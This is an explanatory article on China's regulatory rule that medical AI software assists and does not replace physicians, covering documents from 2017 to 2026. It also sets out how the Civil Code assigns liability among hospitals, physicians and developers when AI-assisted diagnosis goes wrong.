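# China's rule that medical AI assists and does not replace doctors, and who is liable when it errs

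## What the official documents say, from 2017 to 2026

Chinese hospitals and clinics use artificial intelligence (AI) to read scans, suggest diagnoses and check prescriptions. Since 2017, China's health ministry has treated the output of such software as a reference for the physician and required a qualified physician to make the diagnosis and write the prescription. This assistance rule does not determine who compensates a patient harmed by a wrong AI suggestion. Courts decide that under the Civil Code, China's general statute of private law. Chinese legal scholars disagree over how much liability the hospital, the physician and the software's developer should each bear for such an error.

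The software is already widespread, including outside big city hospitals. In September 2026 a ministry official told a conference in Hangzhou that decision support for general practitioners had reached 900 counties and districts in 28 provinces, and another 21 districts in Beijing, Shanghai, Tianjin and Chongqing. The figures come from *国家卫生健康委：基层医疗卫生机构已开展19项智能应用* (2026), a report by 央视新闻, the state broadcaster's news service.

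### The ministry and the weight of its documents

The National Health Commission (NHC, 国家卫生健康委) has been China's health ministry since 2018, when it replaced the National Health and Family Planning Commission. It writes the national rules for hospitals and physicians, which provincial, city and county health commissions enforce. A separate drug regulator, the National Medical Products Administration, approves medical software for sale.

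The NHC's documents differ a good deal in legal force. The strongest instrument it can issue by itself is a departmental rule, which it publishes as a numbered order. The NHC's *医疗技术临床应用管理办法* (2018), which governs how hospitals bring medical techniques into use, is a departmental rule and was the new ministry's Order No. 1. Notices and opinions rank lower. A technical norm sets minimum conditions, such as staff, equipment and training, for using a technique. A supervision rule like the one the NHC wrote for online care gives local health commissions a standard to inspect against. A policy opinion sets goals and tasks for the administration and leaves most of the detail to others.

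The 2017 norm on AI diagnosis, the 2022 rules on online care and the 2025 opinions on AI in health care were all issued by notice or opinion, not by order. Under the ministry's 2025 order on penalty procedure, health authorities penalise people and organisations that violate laws, regulations or departmental rules, a list that does not include norms or opinions (国家卫生健康委, 2025). A hospital that departs from a norm or opinion therefore risks a fine only if the same conduct also violates something on that list. In a civil suit, however, the breach of a treatment norm can still count against the hospital under the Civil Code.

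### The 2017 norm on AI-assisted diagnosis

The ministry was regulating medical AI before most hospitals had any. Its list of restricted techniques, *限制临床应用的医疗技术* (2015), put AI-assisted diagnosis and treatment in the same group as proton radiotherapy and ventricular assist devices. The ministry considered these techniques safe and effective, but difficult and risky enough that only hospitals meeting set conditions should offer them. In 2017 it set out the conditions in 15 technical norms, including *人工智能辅助诊断技术管理规范* (2017), the management norm for AI-assisted diagnosis.

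The norm covered diagnostic software and decision-support systems that had proved effective in clinical trials and had a major influence on clinical decisions. Software had such an influence if, for example, it affected the choice of treatment or whether the patient went on to an invasive procedure, or if it added markedly to the patient's costs. The norm did not cover instruments with embedded AI, so on a natural reading it applied to a separate program that interprets CT images but not to a scanner with the same function built in.

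The assistance rule comes from its central sentence, which says AI output "cannot serve as the final clinical diagnosis" and is for assistance and reference only. A qualified clinical physician must determine the final diagnosis. Another clause went further and required at least two physicians, each with five years or more of clinical work in the relevant specialty, to make the decision and issue the diagnostic opinion. The software's operator also needed five years' experience.

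The norm required physicians to hold at least the rank of attending physician, train for six months, complete 20 hours of theory and take part in at least 20 supervised AI-assisted diagnoses. Senior physicians could skip the training if they had 15 years of clinical experience and had carried out at least 300 AI-assisted diagnoses in the previous five years without a serious adverse event. Hospitals had to keep a database, report every case and undergo assessments that included how often AI-assisted diagnoses were correct. They also had to obtain written consent when the use of AI involved an invasive examination, but the norm contained no general duty to tell patients that software had helped with their diagnosis. It had no provisions on compensation.

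Many of these requirements seem to have been designed for surgery. The companion norm on AI-assisted treatment, *人工智能辅助治疗技术管理规范* (2017), has the same six-month and 20-hour requirements, followed by ten operations on animals. They suit that norm because, despite its title, it applies only to robotic surgical systems. It never covered software that recommends a drug or a course of treatment. If either norm did, it was the one on diagnosis, through the words "decision support". Case-by-case reporting and two experienced signatories per patient were much harder to manage for a program that may process every chest scan in a hospital than in surgery.

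### The repeal of 2022

The 2017 norm is no longer in force nationally. On 30 March 2022 the NHC issued a new list of restricted techniques, with new norms for each, and in the same notice repealed the 2017 notice that contained all 15 old norms. The full text is in 内蒙古自治区卫生健康委's *转发国家卫生健康委办公厅关于印发国家限制类技术目录和临床应用管理规范（2022年版）的通知* (2022), the circular by which Inner Mongolia's health commission passed the notice on to its hospitals. The new list has 12 entries. It still includes AI-assisted treatment, again defined only as robotic surgery, but no longer includes AI-assisted diagnosis.

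In an English summary of the change, the consultancy Cisema lists AI-assisted diagnosis among five techniques that the NHC removed from its restricted list, and says each province was to study whether to restrict them locally. Within months, Anhui's health commission put three of the five on the province's own list, but not AI-assisted diagnosis. The three were skin grafts from donors and two kinds of head and face surgery (安徽省卫健委, *关于印发安徽省限制类技术目录和临床应用管理规范（2022年版）的通知*, 2022).

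Where no province has intervened, the default in the 2018 measures applies, and each hospital manages its own use of any technique that is neither banned nor restricted. The hospital carries the main responsibility for how its staff use the technique, and its head is the first person answerable for that management. This is a duty of proper management owed to the health authorities, and it does not address damages.

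The repeal removed the requirements for two signatories and six months of training, along with the only national text that explicitly said, for ordinary hospital care, that software may not give the final diagnosis. The general law on physicians still allows only registered physicians to practise medicine. The more likely reason for the repeal is that AI diagnosis had stopped looking like a rare and dangerous procedure. Nothing in the 2022 notice suggests that the NHC had come to think software could diagnose alone. The 2017 sentence is no longer binding, however, and the case for the rule in a hospital ward now rests on the licensing of physicians and the wording of later policy.

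### Online care: the rule in its strictest form

Seven weeks before the repeal, the NHC and the national administration of traditional Chinese medicine had also written the rule into *关于印发互联网诊疗监管细则（试行）的通知* (国家卫生健康委, 2022), which contains trial rules for supervising online diagnosis and treatment. The trial rules apply to licensed medical institutions that see patients over the internet. In China these must be follow-up patients, so a physician who finds that a consultation is really a first visit must end it and send the patient to a physical hospital.

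Article 13 requires physicians to verify their identity before seeing a patient, so that the person providing the care is the physician in question. Other people and AI software "may not impersonate or replace the physician" in providing that care. This is the plainest statement in the NHC's texts on AI that software cannot take the doctor's place, and it applies only to online care. It is worded this way because a patient on a phone cannot see who or what is typing.

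Article 21 requires the physician who sees the patient to issue the prescription personally, and strictly forbids using AI to generate prescriptions automatically. It also forbids supplying the drug before the prescription exists, which suggests the ministry had in mind platforms that sell the medicine first and produce the prescription afterwards.

The rules do not define automatic generation. Using software to issue a prescription with no physician involved is plainly illegal. A physician who thinks about the case, looks at a suggested drug and dose, and then writes the prescription has probably complied. The unclear case is a physician who clicks "approve" on finished drafts a few hundred times a day, because the physician formally issues each prescription but software generates it. The requirement that the physician issue the prescription "personally" suggests that a click alone is not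 enough, but the wording is not conclusive.

Article 39 leaves the implementing measures to the provinces. Beijing repeated the ban on automatically generated prescriptions in draft measures in 2023, and Hunan repeated it in 2025. Local bans like these restate Article 21 in substance, although press coverage can make them seem new.

Articles 34 to 36 are the only provisions in this group of texts that deal with legal liability at any length. An internet hospital that has its own licence and is a separate institution bears the liability itself. If it is only a second name for a physical hospital, the physical hospital is liable. Partners in an internet hospital are liable under their cooperation agreement and the law. A software company that helps to run the service might count as such a partner, though the article does not mention software. Breaches of the law on physicians and similar statutes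 carry the consequences set out in those statutes, and the existing regulations on medical accidents and disputes apply when a patient is harmed.

Articles 13 and 21 carry no penalty of their own, but the rules do require records that could serve as evidence. Hospitals must keep online medical records for at least 15 years and records of the consultation, including chat, audio and video, for at least three. The whole process must be traceable. In a dispute over whether a physician or a program wrote a prescription, these records would matter more than the wording of the ban.

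### The 2024 list and the 2025 opinions

After 2022 the ministry turned from restricting AI to promoting its use. 国家卫生健康委's *卫生健康行业人工智能应用场景参考指引*, a 2024 reference guide, describes 84 uses of AI, from reading scans to managing hospital car parks. It creates no duties, but its wording shows what role the ministry intended for AI. The software recommends possible diagnoses, further tests, drugs and referrals to general practitioners, and helps them complete the diagnosis. In the pharmacy it checks prescriptions and warns about unsuitable ones. Before a consultation it collects the patient's history for the physician to consult and quote. The guide does use the word "replace" for patient enquiries, where AI takes over from traditional hospital guides and human customer service.

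A few of the guide's entries are harder to reconcile with the assistance rule. The one on acupuncture and massage robots lists "autonomous assessment and diagnosis" among their capabilities. Another proposes that discharged patients consult experts online "or their digital doubles". If such a consultation amounted to diagnosis or treatment by a licensed internet hospital, it would seem to conflict with Article 13. The guide does not address this, and as a reference document it could not override the 2022 rules.

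The main policy text came a year later. On 20 October 2025 the NHC and four other national bodies, including the ministry of industry and the state planning commission, issued implementation opinions on "AI plus health care". The opinions set 24 tasks with two deadlines. By 2027, medical institutions should widely use AI to assist primary care, support specialists' decisions and provide services to patients. By 2030, AI assistance should cover nearly all primary care, and hospitals of the second grade and above (roughly county level and up) should commonly use AI for imaging and treatment decisions.

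The opinions, whose text is in the gazette of the National Health Commission (国家卫生健康委), consistently describe AI software as assisting doctors. They say it gives "assisted diagnosis" and "assisted decision-making", provides services to physicians and improves their ability to diagnose. The opinions do not state that AI cannot replace doctors, and they do not assign liability for errors.

Two phrases among the 24 tasks omit the word "assisted". One is a heading about "intelligent diagnosis" of medical images, though the paragraph under it describes assisted diagnosis, draft reports and suggested treatment plans. The other is in the public health task, which calls for early "intelligent diagnosis" of occupational diseases. These phrases are weak evidence of a change in policy. But describing AI's role as "assisted" diagnosis is also weaker than an explicit prohibition, and a hospital that let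 software issue unsigned reports would not have broken any particular sentence of the opinions.

Their section on supervision calls for grading AI products by user, purpose and risk, registering large models, and clarifying supervisory duties. Those duties belong to the regulators and do not determine how a hospital and its supplier divide losses.

### Statements and guidelines of 2026

One official has since come close to restating the rule, though in the context of hospital management. In 人民日报's *推动人工智能更好赋能卫生健康治理* (2026), Gan Ge, who heads the NHC's institute for hospital management, called for human review, traceable responsibility and ways to correct mistakes, and warned against simply letting algorithmic results replace professional judgement. The article is about running and supervising hospitals, and these remarks concern management decisions and regulatory findings, not diagnosis.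 They broadly fit the assistance rule, but they come from one official's newspaper essay.

Practice seems to lag behind the principle. In July, Xinhua's 董 (2026) wrote in *AI医疗迅猛发展 如何优化就医格局* that the sector urgently needs a stronger chain of responsibility for when AI screens first and a doctor reviews. People in the field fear that AI will give wrong prompts where the training data are skewed or the disease is rare, which is where the reviewing doctor matters most. 董 also reports that hospitals cannot charge patients separately for AI-assisted diagnosis, so pricing also treats the software as part of the physician's service. Some hospital managers complain that this leaves them no way to recover development costs, which can run to millions of yuan.

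On 27 August 2026, ethics guidelines for research on AI in medical imaging appeared on the science ministry's website. According to 科技日报's *推动人工智能医学影像负责任创新* (2026), the medical subcommittee of the national science and technology ethics committee drew them up, and they cover basic research on algorithms, technical development, clinical validation and the step from research into application. They are not an NHC rule on hospital AI, and they do not chiefly address radiologists using approved products in routine work.

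### The drug regulator's parallel limit

The drug regulator has reached much the same position through its regulation of products. Software that helps diagnose disease from medical images generally needs a registration certificate as a medical device, which states what the product is for and who may use it. For AI diagnostic products, the certificate commonly includes a warning that the software must not be the sole basis for a clinical decision.

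The regulator has issued guidance on software for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can blind people with diabetes. The software sorts photographs of the retina by whether the disease has reached its second stage, when the patient should go to a specialist eye clinic instead of returning to a local clinic for regular checks. The guidance places such software in class III, the class for the highest-risk devices, and recommends a product name that contains the words "assisted diagnosis". Nobody may base a clinical decision on the algorithm's result alone. A physician must judge both the quality of the photograph and the result, change the result or have the photograph retaken if necessary, and sign the report before it takes effect.

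This partly fills the gap left by the 2022 repeal. A hospital that uses a registered product without a physician's review is using it outside its approved purpose, regardless of the 2017 norm's status. But the limit applies to the registered product, so it does little to restrict general-purpose chatbots that are not registered as medical devices.

### Who decides, and who pays

The documents all leave the decision to the physician, though their legal force varies. The online rules require the physician's own act, the drug regulator requires the physician's review, and the policy documents assume both. No provision in them implies that the physician must therefore pay when the decision is wrong. The nearest thing to a rule on payment is Article 34 of the online rules, which names the institution, as the Civil Code does for the faults of medical staff. The developer's share is even less certain,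 because a warning that software is only an aid covers how the hospital should use the product, not what happens if the product itself is defective. A physician's duty to decide can help a court determine whether somebody was at fault, but who owes the patient money, and who can recover it from whom, depends on the Civil Code.

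## How the Civil Code assigns liability for a medical AI error

Under the Civil Code, an injured patient can claim compensation if the medical institution or its staff were at fault in treating the patient, or if a product they used was defective. Neither ground mentions AI, so a court applies the same articles to a tumour missed by software as to a misread X-ray or a broken implant. The articles are in the National People's Congress' *Book of Tort Liability of Civil Code of China* (2020), in force since 1 January 2021.

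Liability for medical harm generally depends on fault, but in some cases the law presumes fault or imposes liability without it. 刘瑞爽 (2025) argues in *人工智能对医疗损害责任归责原则影响的探讨* that these rules still work for AI as long as the software's behaviour does not change who is treating the patient or what caused the harm. A hospital that follows the assistance rule should normally meet that condition, because a physician still makes the diagnosis.

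### Fault in treatment

Under Article 1218, the medical institution pays if a patient suffers harm during diagnosis or treatment and the institution or its staff are at fault. A patient whose cancer went unnoticed therefore sues the hospital, not the radiologist who signed the report. The hospital may then seek to recover the money from the radiologist, but Article 1191, the general rule for employers, allows this only if the radiologist acted intentionally or with gross negligence. The hospital or its insurer bears the cost of an ordinary mistake. The State Council's 2018 regulation on medical disputes, *医疗纠纷预防和处理条例*, encourages hospitals to carry liability insurance.

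A hospital can also be at fault even when no physician was careless. For example, it may have used software for a purpose its registration doesn't cover, failed to train staff to use it, or assigned a radiologist more scans than one person could properly check.

Article 1221 sets the usual test of fault, which is whether care met the medical standard of the time. When a doctor uses AI, the question is what a competent physician would have done with both the scan and the software's output. Under the assistance rule, "the software found nothing" is a weak defense. The standard can also change, so if nearly every hospital comes to use software that catches small nodules, a hospital that reads scans without it may eventually have to justify not using it.

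The Supreme People's Court issued an interpretation on medical damage disputes in December 2017 and revised it in 2020 to fit the Civil Code. *Court* (2017), a news item on the National Health Commission's English site, covered the interpretation's rule on emergency treatment without the family's consent, but the provisions on fault and proof matter more for AI. Courts judge fault by laws, regulations, ministry rules and treatment norms. They may also consider the urgency of the case, differences between patients, the local standard of medicine and the qualifications of the hospital and its staff. A county hospital may therefore face a somewhat lower standard than a leading hospital in Beijing.

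The patient carries most of the burden of proof. In *医疗护理损害纠纷证明责任研究*, 贠丹 and 汪勇辉 (2025) list what the patient must prove under current law: who acted, what harm followed, that there was fault, and that the fault caused the harm. Few patients can prove fault and causation on their own. The court's interpretation lets them apply for an expert appraisal instead, and in practice the appraisal often decides the case.

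Article 1219 adds a claim for failure to inform. Medical staff must explain the illness and the treatment, and before surgery or a special examination or treatment they must also explain the risks and alternatives and obtain explicit consent. Using AI to read an ordinary CT scan does not obviously make it a "special examination", so the article contains no clear duty to disclose the use of AI. The 2022 online-care rules require hospitals to explain the rules and risks of online care and obtain consent, but that provision does not mention AI either. In *AI+医疗，前景可期更需厘清边界*, a People's Daily article by 杨彦帆 and 陆凡冰 (2026), however, Deng Yong, a professor of health law, argues that patients must understand how AI affects their care and have the right to decide whether to accept it. Even if a court agreed, the patient would have to show that the failure to disclose caused harm, which is difficult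 if the patient would have had the same scan anyway.

The hospital has three defences under Article 1224. It does not pay if the patient or a close relative refused to cooperate with proper treatment, if staff took reasonable care in an emergency such as saving a dying patient, or if the condition was too hard to diagnose or treat by the medical standard of the time. If the patient or relative did not cooperate but the hospital was also at fault, the hospital still pays a corresponding share. The third defence is likely to matter most in AI cases, because a program can sometimes detect what a competent human reader cannot.

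### How breaking a ministry norm can prove fault

The assistance rule affects compensation most directly through Article 1222. Under that article, the law presumes that the institution was at fault if the patient was harmed and the institution broke "laws, administrative regulations, rules" or other relevant norms on diagnosis and treatment. The same presumption applies if the institution hid medical records, refused to hand them over, or lost, forged, altered or illegally destroyed them.

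The list in Article 1222 follows the ranking of Chinese legal texts. State Council regulations rank below statutes and above ministry rules, as Wang and Oliphant (2011) explain in *Yangge Dance*, their history of Chinese malpractice liability. The NHC's notices on AI rank lower still, so they can count under Article 1222 only as "other relevant norms on diagnosis and treatment", a phrase that seems broad enough to cover some of them. The ministry's own measures on medical quality, *医疗质量管理办法* (2016), make it responsible for organising the drafting of norms, standards and guidelines in this field.

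Only some provisions in NHC documents are norms on treatment. The 2017 norm on AI-assisted diagnosis was arguably one, because it governed who could make a diagnosis and how. A court could still apply it to a scan read while it was in force, but not to one read after its repeal in 2022. The online rules' ban on automatically generated prescriptions also governs treatment directly. Their requirement to upload data to a provincial platform does not, and breaching it should not help a patient prove a wrong diagnosis. The 2025 opinions contain little that a hospital could breach while treating a patient.

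For ordinary hospital care, the Physicians Law is probably the better basis since the repeal. It requires physicians to examine the patient personally before they carry out medical measures or sign medical certificates. Because it is a statute, it falls under Article 1222 without any dispute over its legal rank. Whether a radiologist breaks this duty by approving an AI report without opening the images is open to interpretation, but the patient has a strong argument.

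The presumption's effect depends on whether the hospital can rebut it. Chinese scholars already disagreed on this under Article 58 of the Tort Liability Law, the predecessor of Article 1222. *医療過誤訴訟における過失の証明と認定（2）* (張, 2014), a comparative study of Chinese and Japanese law, sorts their views into four: a conditional shift in the burden of proof, a legal presumption of fact, a legal fiction, and prima facie evidence. The hospital could not rebut a legal fiction, but under the other three views it could try to show that its staff took proper care.

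The text of the Code favours treating the presumption of fault as rebuttable. Under Article 1165, a party whom the law presumes to be at fault is liable if it cannot prove otherwise, which implies that it may try to. For example, one very experienced radiologist might have carefully studied and signed a scan in 2021, when the 2017 norm required two physicians. The hospital would have broken the norm, but it could argue that the diagnosis met the standard of care.

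The presumption also covers only fault, so the patient must still prove that the breach caused the harm. If a program illegally writes a prescription, but the drug and dose are right and the patient suffers a rare reaction that no physician could have foreseen, the hospital has broken the rule but has not caused the harm.

### A defective medical product

Article 1223 covers harm from defective drugs, disinfection products and medical devices, and from substandard blood. The patient may claim compensation from either the producer or the medical institution. If the institution pays, it can recover the money from the responsible producer. The patient does not have to prove carelessness, but the claim requires a defect. The article applies to AI software only if software counts as a product, which some scholars dispute.

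The article names the holder of a drug's marketing licence, the producer and the blood supplier, but not the registrant of a medical device. A registrant that develops its own software is the obvious "producer", but it is less clear who the producer is if one company holds the certificate and another wrote the algorithm. The Chinese term is only "producer" (生产者), but the English version on the legislature's website, the National People's Congress' *Civil Code of China* (2020), translates it as "manufacturer of the drug", which would exclude device makers. In *人工智能辅助医疗侵权的归责困境与消解*, 刘谢慈 and 张璧瑜 (2024) want to widen the range of companies that count as producers of medical AI.

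The Code's general rules on product liability also apply. Article 1202 makes the producer liable for harm caused by a defect. Article 1203 lets the victim claim from the seller too, and lets the seller or producer who pays recover from the other if the other caused the defect. Article 1206 requires producers and sellers who discover a defect after release to act in time, for example by stopping sales, issuing a warning or recalling the product, and makes them liable for any further harm caused by a late or inadequate response. This rule is especially relevant to software, because the supplier can change it after the sale. Article 1207 allows punitive damages if the defect kills someone or seriously harms their health and the defendant either knew of the defect and still made or sold the product, or failed to take effective remedial measures.

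The Supreme People's Court's interpretation gives patients a lighter burden of proof in a product liability claim than in a fault claim. The patient must show that the hospital used the product and that harm followed, and can ask for an appraisal of causation. A defendant that denies liability must prove that the product had no defect.

A patient's loss can also come from both a defective product and careless treatment. Article 1172, the Code's general rule for separate wrongs that combine to cause the same harm, makes each wrongdoer liable for a share of the loss, or for an equal share if nobody can determine the proportions. The court's interpretation is more generous to patients in medical cases, allowing them to hold the hospital and the producer jointly and severally liable and collect the whole sum from either. Whichever pays can then recover from the other according to how much the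 treatment and the defect each contributed to the harm.

Chinese courts sometimes hold one defendant liable for the whole loss and another jointly liable for only a percentage of it. 王利明 (2026) defends this approach in *论比例连带责任*, using a bond fraud case in which a law firm was jointly liable for up to 5 percent of investors' losses and a rating agency for up to 10 percent. 王利明 argues that the defendants should divide the loss among themselves mainly according to fault and causal contribution, and that anyone who pays more than their share should be able to recover the excess from the others. A court could apply the same reasoning to a hospital and a software company, though the medical interpretation already provides for full joint liability.

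### The physician's own exposure

Even if a patient cannot sue a radiologist for damages, the radiologist may still lose the right to practise. The Physicians Law (*中华人民共和国医师法*, 2021) requires physicians to follow the norms of practice. If a physician breaks them and causes a medical accident or another serious consequence, the health authority can issue a warning. In serious cases it can suspend the physician for six months to a year or revoke the licence.

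Criminal liability requires much more serious fault. Under Article 335 of the Criminal Law, medical staff whose serious irresponsibility kills a patient or gravely damages the patient's health face up to three years in prison. When deciding whether to open such cases, police and prosecutors use standards that include a serious breach of checking and review procedures as one form of serious irresponsibility. A radiologist who approves hundreds of AI reports without reading them is much closer to meeting that standard than one who looks at a scan and misjudges it.

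These consequences are separate from compensation. A physician may receive no penalty for a mistake that leaves the hospital owing a large sum, or may be disciplined for a breach that caused no loss.

### An invented example: the missed lung nodule

Suppose a man has a chest CT scan at a county hospital that uses registered software to look for lung nodules. The scan shows a nodule, but the hospital's report does not mention it. A year later he learns that he has advanced lung cancer. His losses, including treatment, lost income and disability compensation, total 600,000 yuan.

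The patient is unlikely to recover the full 600,000 yuan, because he would have had cancer even if the hospital had reported the nodule. A court would ask experts how much the delay contributed. Experts usually grade a contribution as the sole, main, equal, secondary or slight cause, or as no cause, and the court converts the grade into a percentage. Under the justice ministry's guide for forensic experts, *医疗损害司法鉴定指南* (2021), they hear both sides before reaching an opinion. Medical associations also carry out appraisals, and the materials of a 2021 conference on the subject, *2021’医疗损害鉴定理论与实务跨界学术交流会会议资料* (2021), include the Chinese Medical Association's provisional rules. If the experts call the delay the main cause and the court sets its share at 60 percent, the patient can claim 360,000 yuan and bears the other 240,000 himself.

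If the software misses a nodule and the radiologist signs the report, the patient's easiest claim is against the hospital. The patient must prove that a competent radiologist would have seen the nodule and that earlier treatment would have reduced the loss. If the nodule was plainly visible, the hospital will probably lose, whatever the software reported. If it was so faint that most competent radiologists would have missed it, the hospital may owe nothing. The patient can also argue that fault should be presumed if the access log shows that the radiologist never opened the images.

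The patient could also sue the producer, but one miss does not make a program defective, since every such program misses some nodules. Without a defect, the hospital bears the whole 360,000 yuan unless it has recourse against the radiologist, whose signing without looking might well qualify as gross negligence. If the software was also defective, for instance because it missed far more nodules of this size than its registration documents stated, the patient could collect the full sum from either the hospital or the producer. If a court attributed two thirds of the contribution to the careless reading and one third to the defect, the hospital would ultimately pay 240,000 yuan and the producer 120,000.

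**If the software flags a nodule and the physician overrules it,** the producer is not liable because its product worked, and the hospital is the only realistic defendant. Overruling the software is not a fault in itself, since physicians are expected to do so under the assistance rule when they disagree. The patient has to show that the decision fell below the standard of care. A radiologist who compared an older scan, saw that the mark had not changed in five years and wrote that down has a good defence. Dismissing the alert in two seconds would leave the radiologist without that defence, and the alert makes it hard to argue that nobody could have seen the nodule.

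If the patient wins, the hospital pays 360,000 yuan and has no recourse against the producer. The outcome may depend on the software's log. Article 1225 requires hospitals to keep medical records and provide them on request, and a hospital that illegally deletes them is presumed to be at fault. The article's list of records includes test reports and pathology materials but not software logs, so the hospital could argue that an AI alert it never copied into the patient's file is not a medical record.

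If a faulty update makes the software skip some scans and mark them "no abnormality", an affected patient can sue the producer, the seller or the hospital for a defective product. The patient does not need to show that the hospital was careless, but must show that the software handled the scan and that the failure delayed the diagnosis. A defendant that denies liability must then prove that the software had no defect, which will be hard if the log shows a batch of scans that the software did not analyse.

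Who finally pays depends on what the hospital's physicians did with those scans. If a radiologist read this one with proper care and the nodule was too faint for a human reader, the hospital can recover from the producer the full 360,000 yuan it pays the patient. If the hospital let scans marked "no abnormality" go out unread, it was also at fault, because a physician should have made the diagnosis. A court might then attribute 75 percent of the harm to the update and 25 percent to the missing review, so the producer would bear 270,000 yuan and the hospital 90,000. The patient could still collect the full amount from the hospital, which would bear the whole loss if the producer had gone bankrupt. If the producer knew about the defect and left the update running, the patient could also seek punitive damages.

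## Who should answer for the error: the main positions

Existing law gives the patient somebody to sue in every version of the lung nodule example. Chinese scholars disagree about who should ultimately bear the loss, how closely a physician must check the software, and whether rules written for careless people and faulty equipment are adequate for a program whose reasoning nobody can fully inspect.

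The debate has almost no court cases to draw on. Wang and Zhou (2025), in *Medical damage liability risk of medical AI*, found no dispute over harm caused by medical AI software in China's public case database. They did find fabricated ones, including a widely read story about a Beijing court hearing the country's first AI misdiagnosis suit in March 2025, with the family claiming 3 million yuan. Wang and Zhou use it as a hypothetical because its invented parties argue much as real ones would. In the story, the company argues that it labelled the product an auxiliary tool and that some misdiagnosis is a matter of statistics. The hospital replies that its doctors had the final say, but 80 percent of its initial cases relied on AI-generated reports, which doctors reviewed for less than two minutes on average.

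### The hospital answers first

The simplest answer is that the hospital pays because it treated the patient. 杨彦帆 and 陆凡冰 report in their People's Daily article of January 2026 that all the experts they interviewed called the medical institution the "first responsible party" in AI-assisted care, since it is the core provider of the service. Huang Xuebing, a chief physician at Peking University Sixth Hospital, told them that AI "is always the doctor's auxiliary tool" and that nobody should treat it as a superior being that can bear responsibility. A counselling robot at Huang's hospital carries out assessments and cognitive-behavioural exercises, but only under a doctor's supervision and within a treatment framework the doctor has set. Li Zixiao, deputy head of Beijing Tiantan Hospital, similarly argued that the treating physician must prescribe drugs because prescribing carries legal responsibility.

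This view follows from the assistance rule, because the hospital answers for its physicians' decisions under Article 1218. The patient can easily identify whom to sue, without having to find out which company wrote the algorithm.

"First responsible party" is not a term in the Civil Code, however, and it has less legal effect than it suggests. A patient with a product claim may sue the producer without suing the hospital. The phrase also does not make the hospital automatically liable for the software's errors, because a claim for careless treatment still depends on fault. According to Chambers' *Healthcare AI 2025* (2025), a guide to the law in this field, using AI gives the hospital no safe harbour, and the hospital must verify the software's conclusion independently.

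The case for holding the hospital liable is strongest where it has installed a general-purpose model on its own servers. Wang and Zhou count more than 830 hospitals that had installed DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model, this way by June 2025. If such a model contributes to a misdiagnosis, they think a claim against the hospital for careless treatment is more likely than a claim against anyone for a defective product. DeepSeek mainly supplies information and advice, and its developer warns that the answers are for reference only.

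Wang and Zhou base part of this argument on the 2017 norm on AI-assisted diagnosis, which they list among current regulations although the NHC repealed it in 2022. Their conclusion can hold without the norm because the Physicians Law still requires physicians to examine patients personally.

### The developer answers when the technology fails

Deng Yong, a professor of health law at Beijing University of Chinese Medicine, also spoke to 杨彦帆 and 陆凡冰, and placed more responsibility on the developer. He said that law and policy in China and abroad generally treat medical AI as a product. So if a technical fault leads to a wrong AI decision, the provider of the device or AI agent should generally be liable, and the hospital can seek recourse against whoever was responsible. Deng regards designers and producers as the main responsible parties, and says they must consider an AI system's intended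 uses and potential risks during design because its decisions are complex and its results unpredictable.

Deng's position is compatible with the hospital answering first, because the hospital can pay the patient and then recover the money from the developer. It is harder to apply when a careful physician would have noticed the technical fault. Deng concedes that the cause of harm is often hard to identify and that such cases are hard to judge. Deng proposes stricter approval of AI products and more detailed liability rules, with separate standards for harm from poor technique, ethical breaches and defective products.

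Others would write the developer's role into law more firmly. Mao Yangdui and Sun Gaojun (茅鸯对, 孙高军, 2021) also use the phrase "first responsible person", but for the company that holds the marketing authorisation. They would support this with transparent, explainable algorithms and regulation graded by risk. In *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (宁金成, 李瑞升, 2020) propose making designers of AI in general liable without fault, alongside producers, because design is complex and separate from manufacture. They would also require the defendant to disprove a design defect. The Supreme People's Court's interpretation already requires this for medical products, so the larger change in medicine would be adding designers as defendants. In *White Paper on AI Healthcare Governance*, Zhao (2026) describes liability as extending from physicians to both developers and data providers.

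Liu and Hou (2026) make the economic argument for this position in *Research on Tort Liability in the Context of Medical Artificial Intelligence*. They say developers and manufacturers should bear the technology's special risks because they profit from it and are best placed to reduce those risks by improving the product or to spread them through prices and insurance. In their view, software should count as having a design defect if, for example, biased training data make it much less accurate for a group such as elderly patients or people with rare diseases, or if flawed logic leads it to plan the wrong path for an operation.

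Wang and Zhou propose a general test, the "rational algorithm". A diagnostic program is defective if it performs below the level that a reasonable algorithm should reach, for instance by often missing obvious lesions. They admit that this test is hard to apply, because a court may find no similar algorithm for comparison, and comparing the program with a human doctor is not objective. They therefore turn to whether the developer took care over the data and the choice of model, explained the product's limits to hospitals, and monitored it after release. A court can answer those questions more easily, but the claim then depends on whether the developer was careless, which a product defect claim is not supposed to require.

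### Software that works without a signature

Chen Bingshu and Wang Yue (陈炳澍, 王玥, 2024) question the assistance rule itself. In *人工智能医疗监管与治理创新*, they object to the requirement that a qualified physician sign off on the result of every approved AI product, however well the software performs. They would remove this requirement where the software is safe enough to work alone, and move liability to the company behind it. Following the World Health Organization's (WHO) 2024 guidance on large multimodal models, they argue that liability should follow the chain from development through provision to use.

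They say that the physician who signs currently bears the legal liability, though the hospital pays compensation. Under their proposal, the patient would sue the registrant instead of the hospital.

Their scheme has three tiers, loosely modelled on the graded regulation of self-driving cars:

- **Low-risk, mature software for a specific task** could work without a physician's signature once tests of the software alone and clinical trials had shown good results. The registrant would bear the medical liability. Their examples are software that screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis and triage software for fractures, brain haemorrhage and pneumonia.
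- **Higher-risk software that helps to detect disease** would stay in class III. It would need strict trials showing that it was safe, effective and better than existing technology, and a physician would still have to sign.
- **Clinical decision-support systems that analyse text, and generative AI**, mostly fall outside device regulation at present. Here Chen and Wang would certify the developer instead of the product, with a third party checking its ethics, security and staff. The model is a pilot that the US drug regulator began in 2017 with nine companies, including Apple and Roche.

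The precedent for the first tier is the WHO's March 2021 update of its tuberculosis screening guidelines. According to Chen and Wang, the update allowed software to replace human readers for chest X-rays of people aged 15 and over for whom the WHO recommends screening. They call it the first WHO disease guideline to recommend using such software without a physician's confirmation. The recommendation covers only screening and triage. It is also conditional, meaning the WHO wanted more evidence, but the expert panel considered the software's readings accurate compared with human ones.

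Chen and Wang then extend the idea from tuberculosis to triage in general. They consider triage software less risky than software that marks or names a lesion, because it ranks patients by urgency and gives no diagnosis. But the triage products they cite appear in their account of approvals in class III, the highest-risk class. Besides a new liability rule, the proposal would therefore require the regulator to reclassify some products or at least rewrite the warning on their certificates. It would also require reconciling unsigned results with the Physicians Law.

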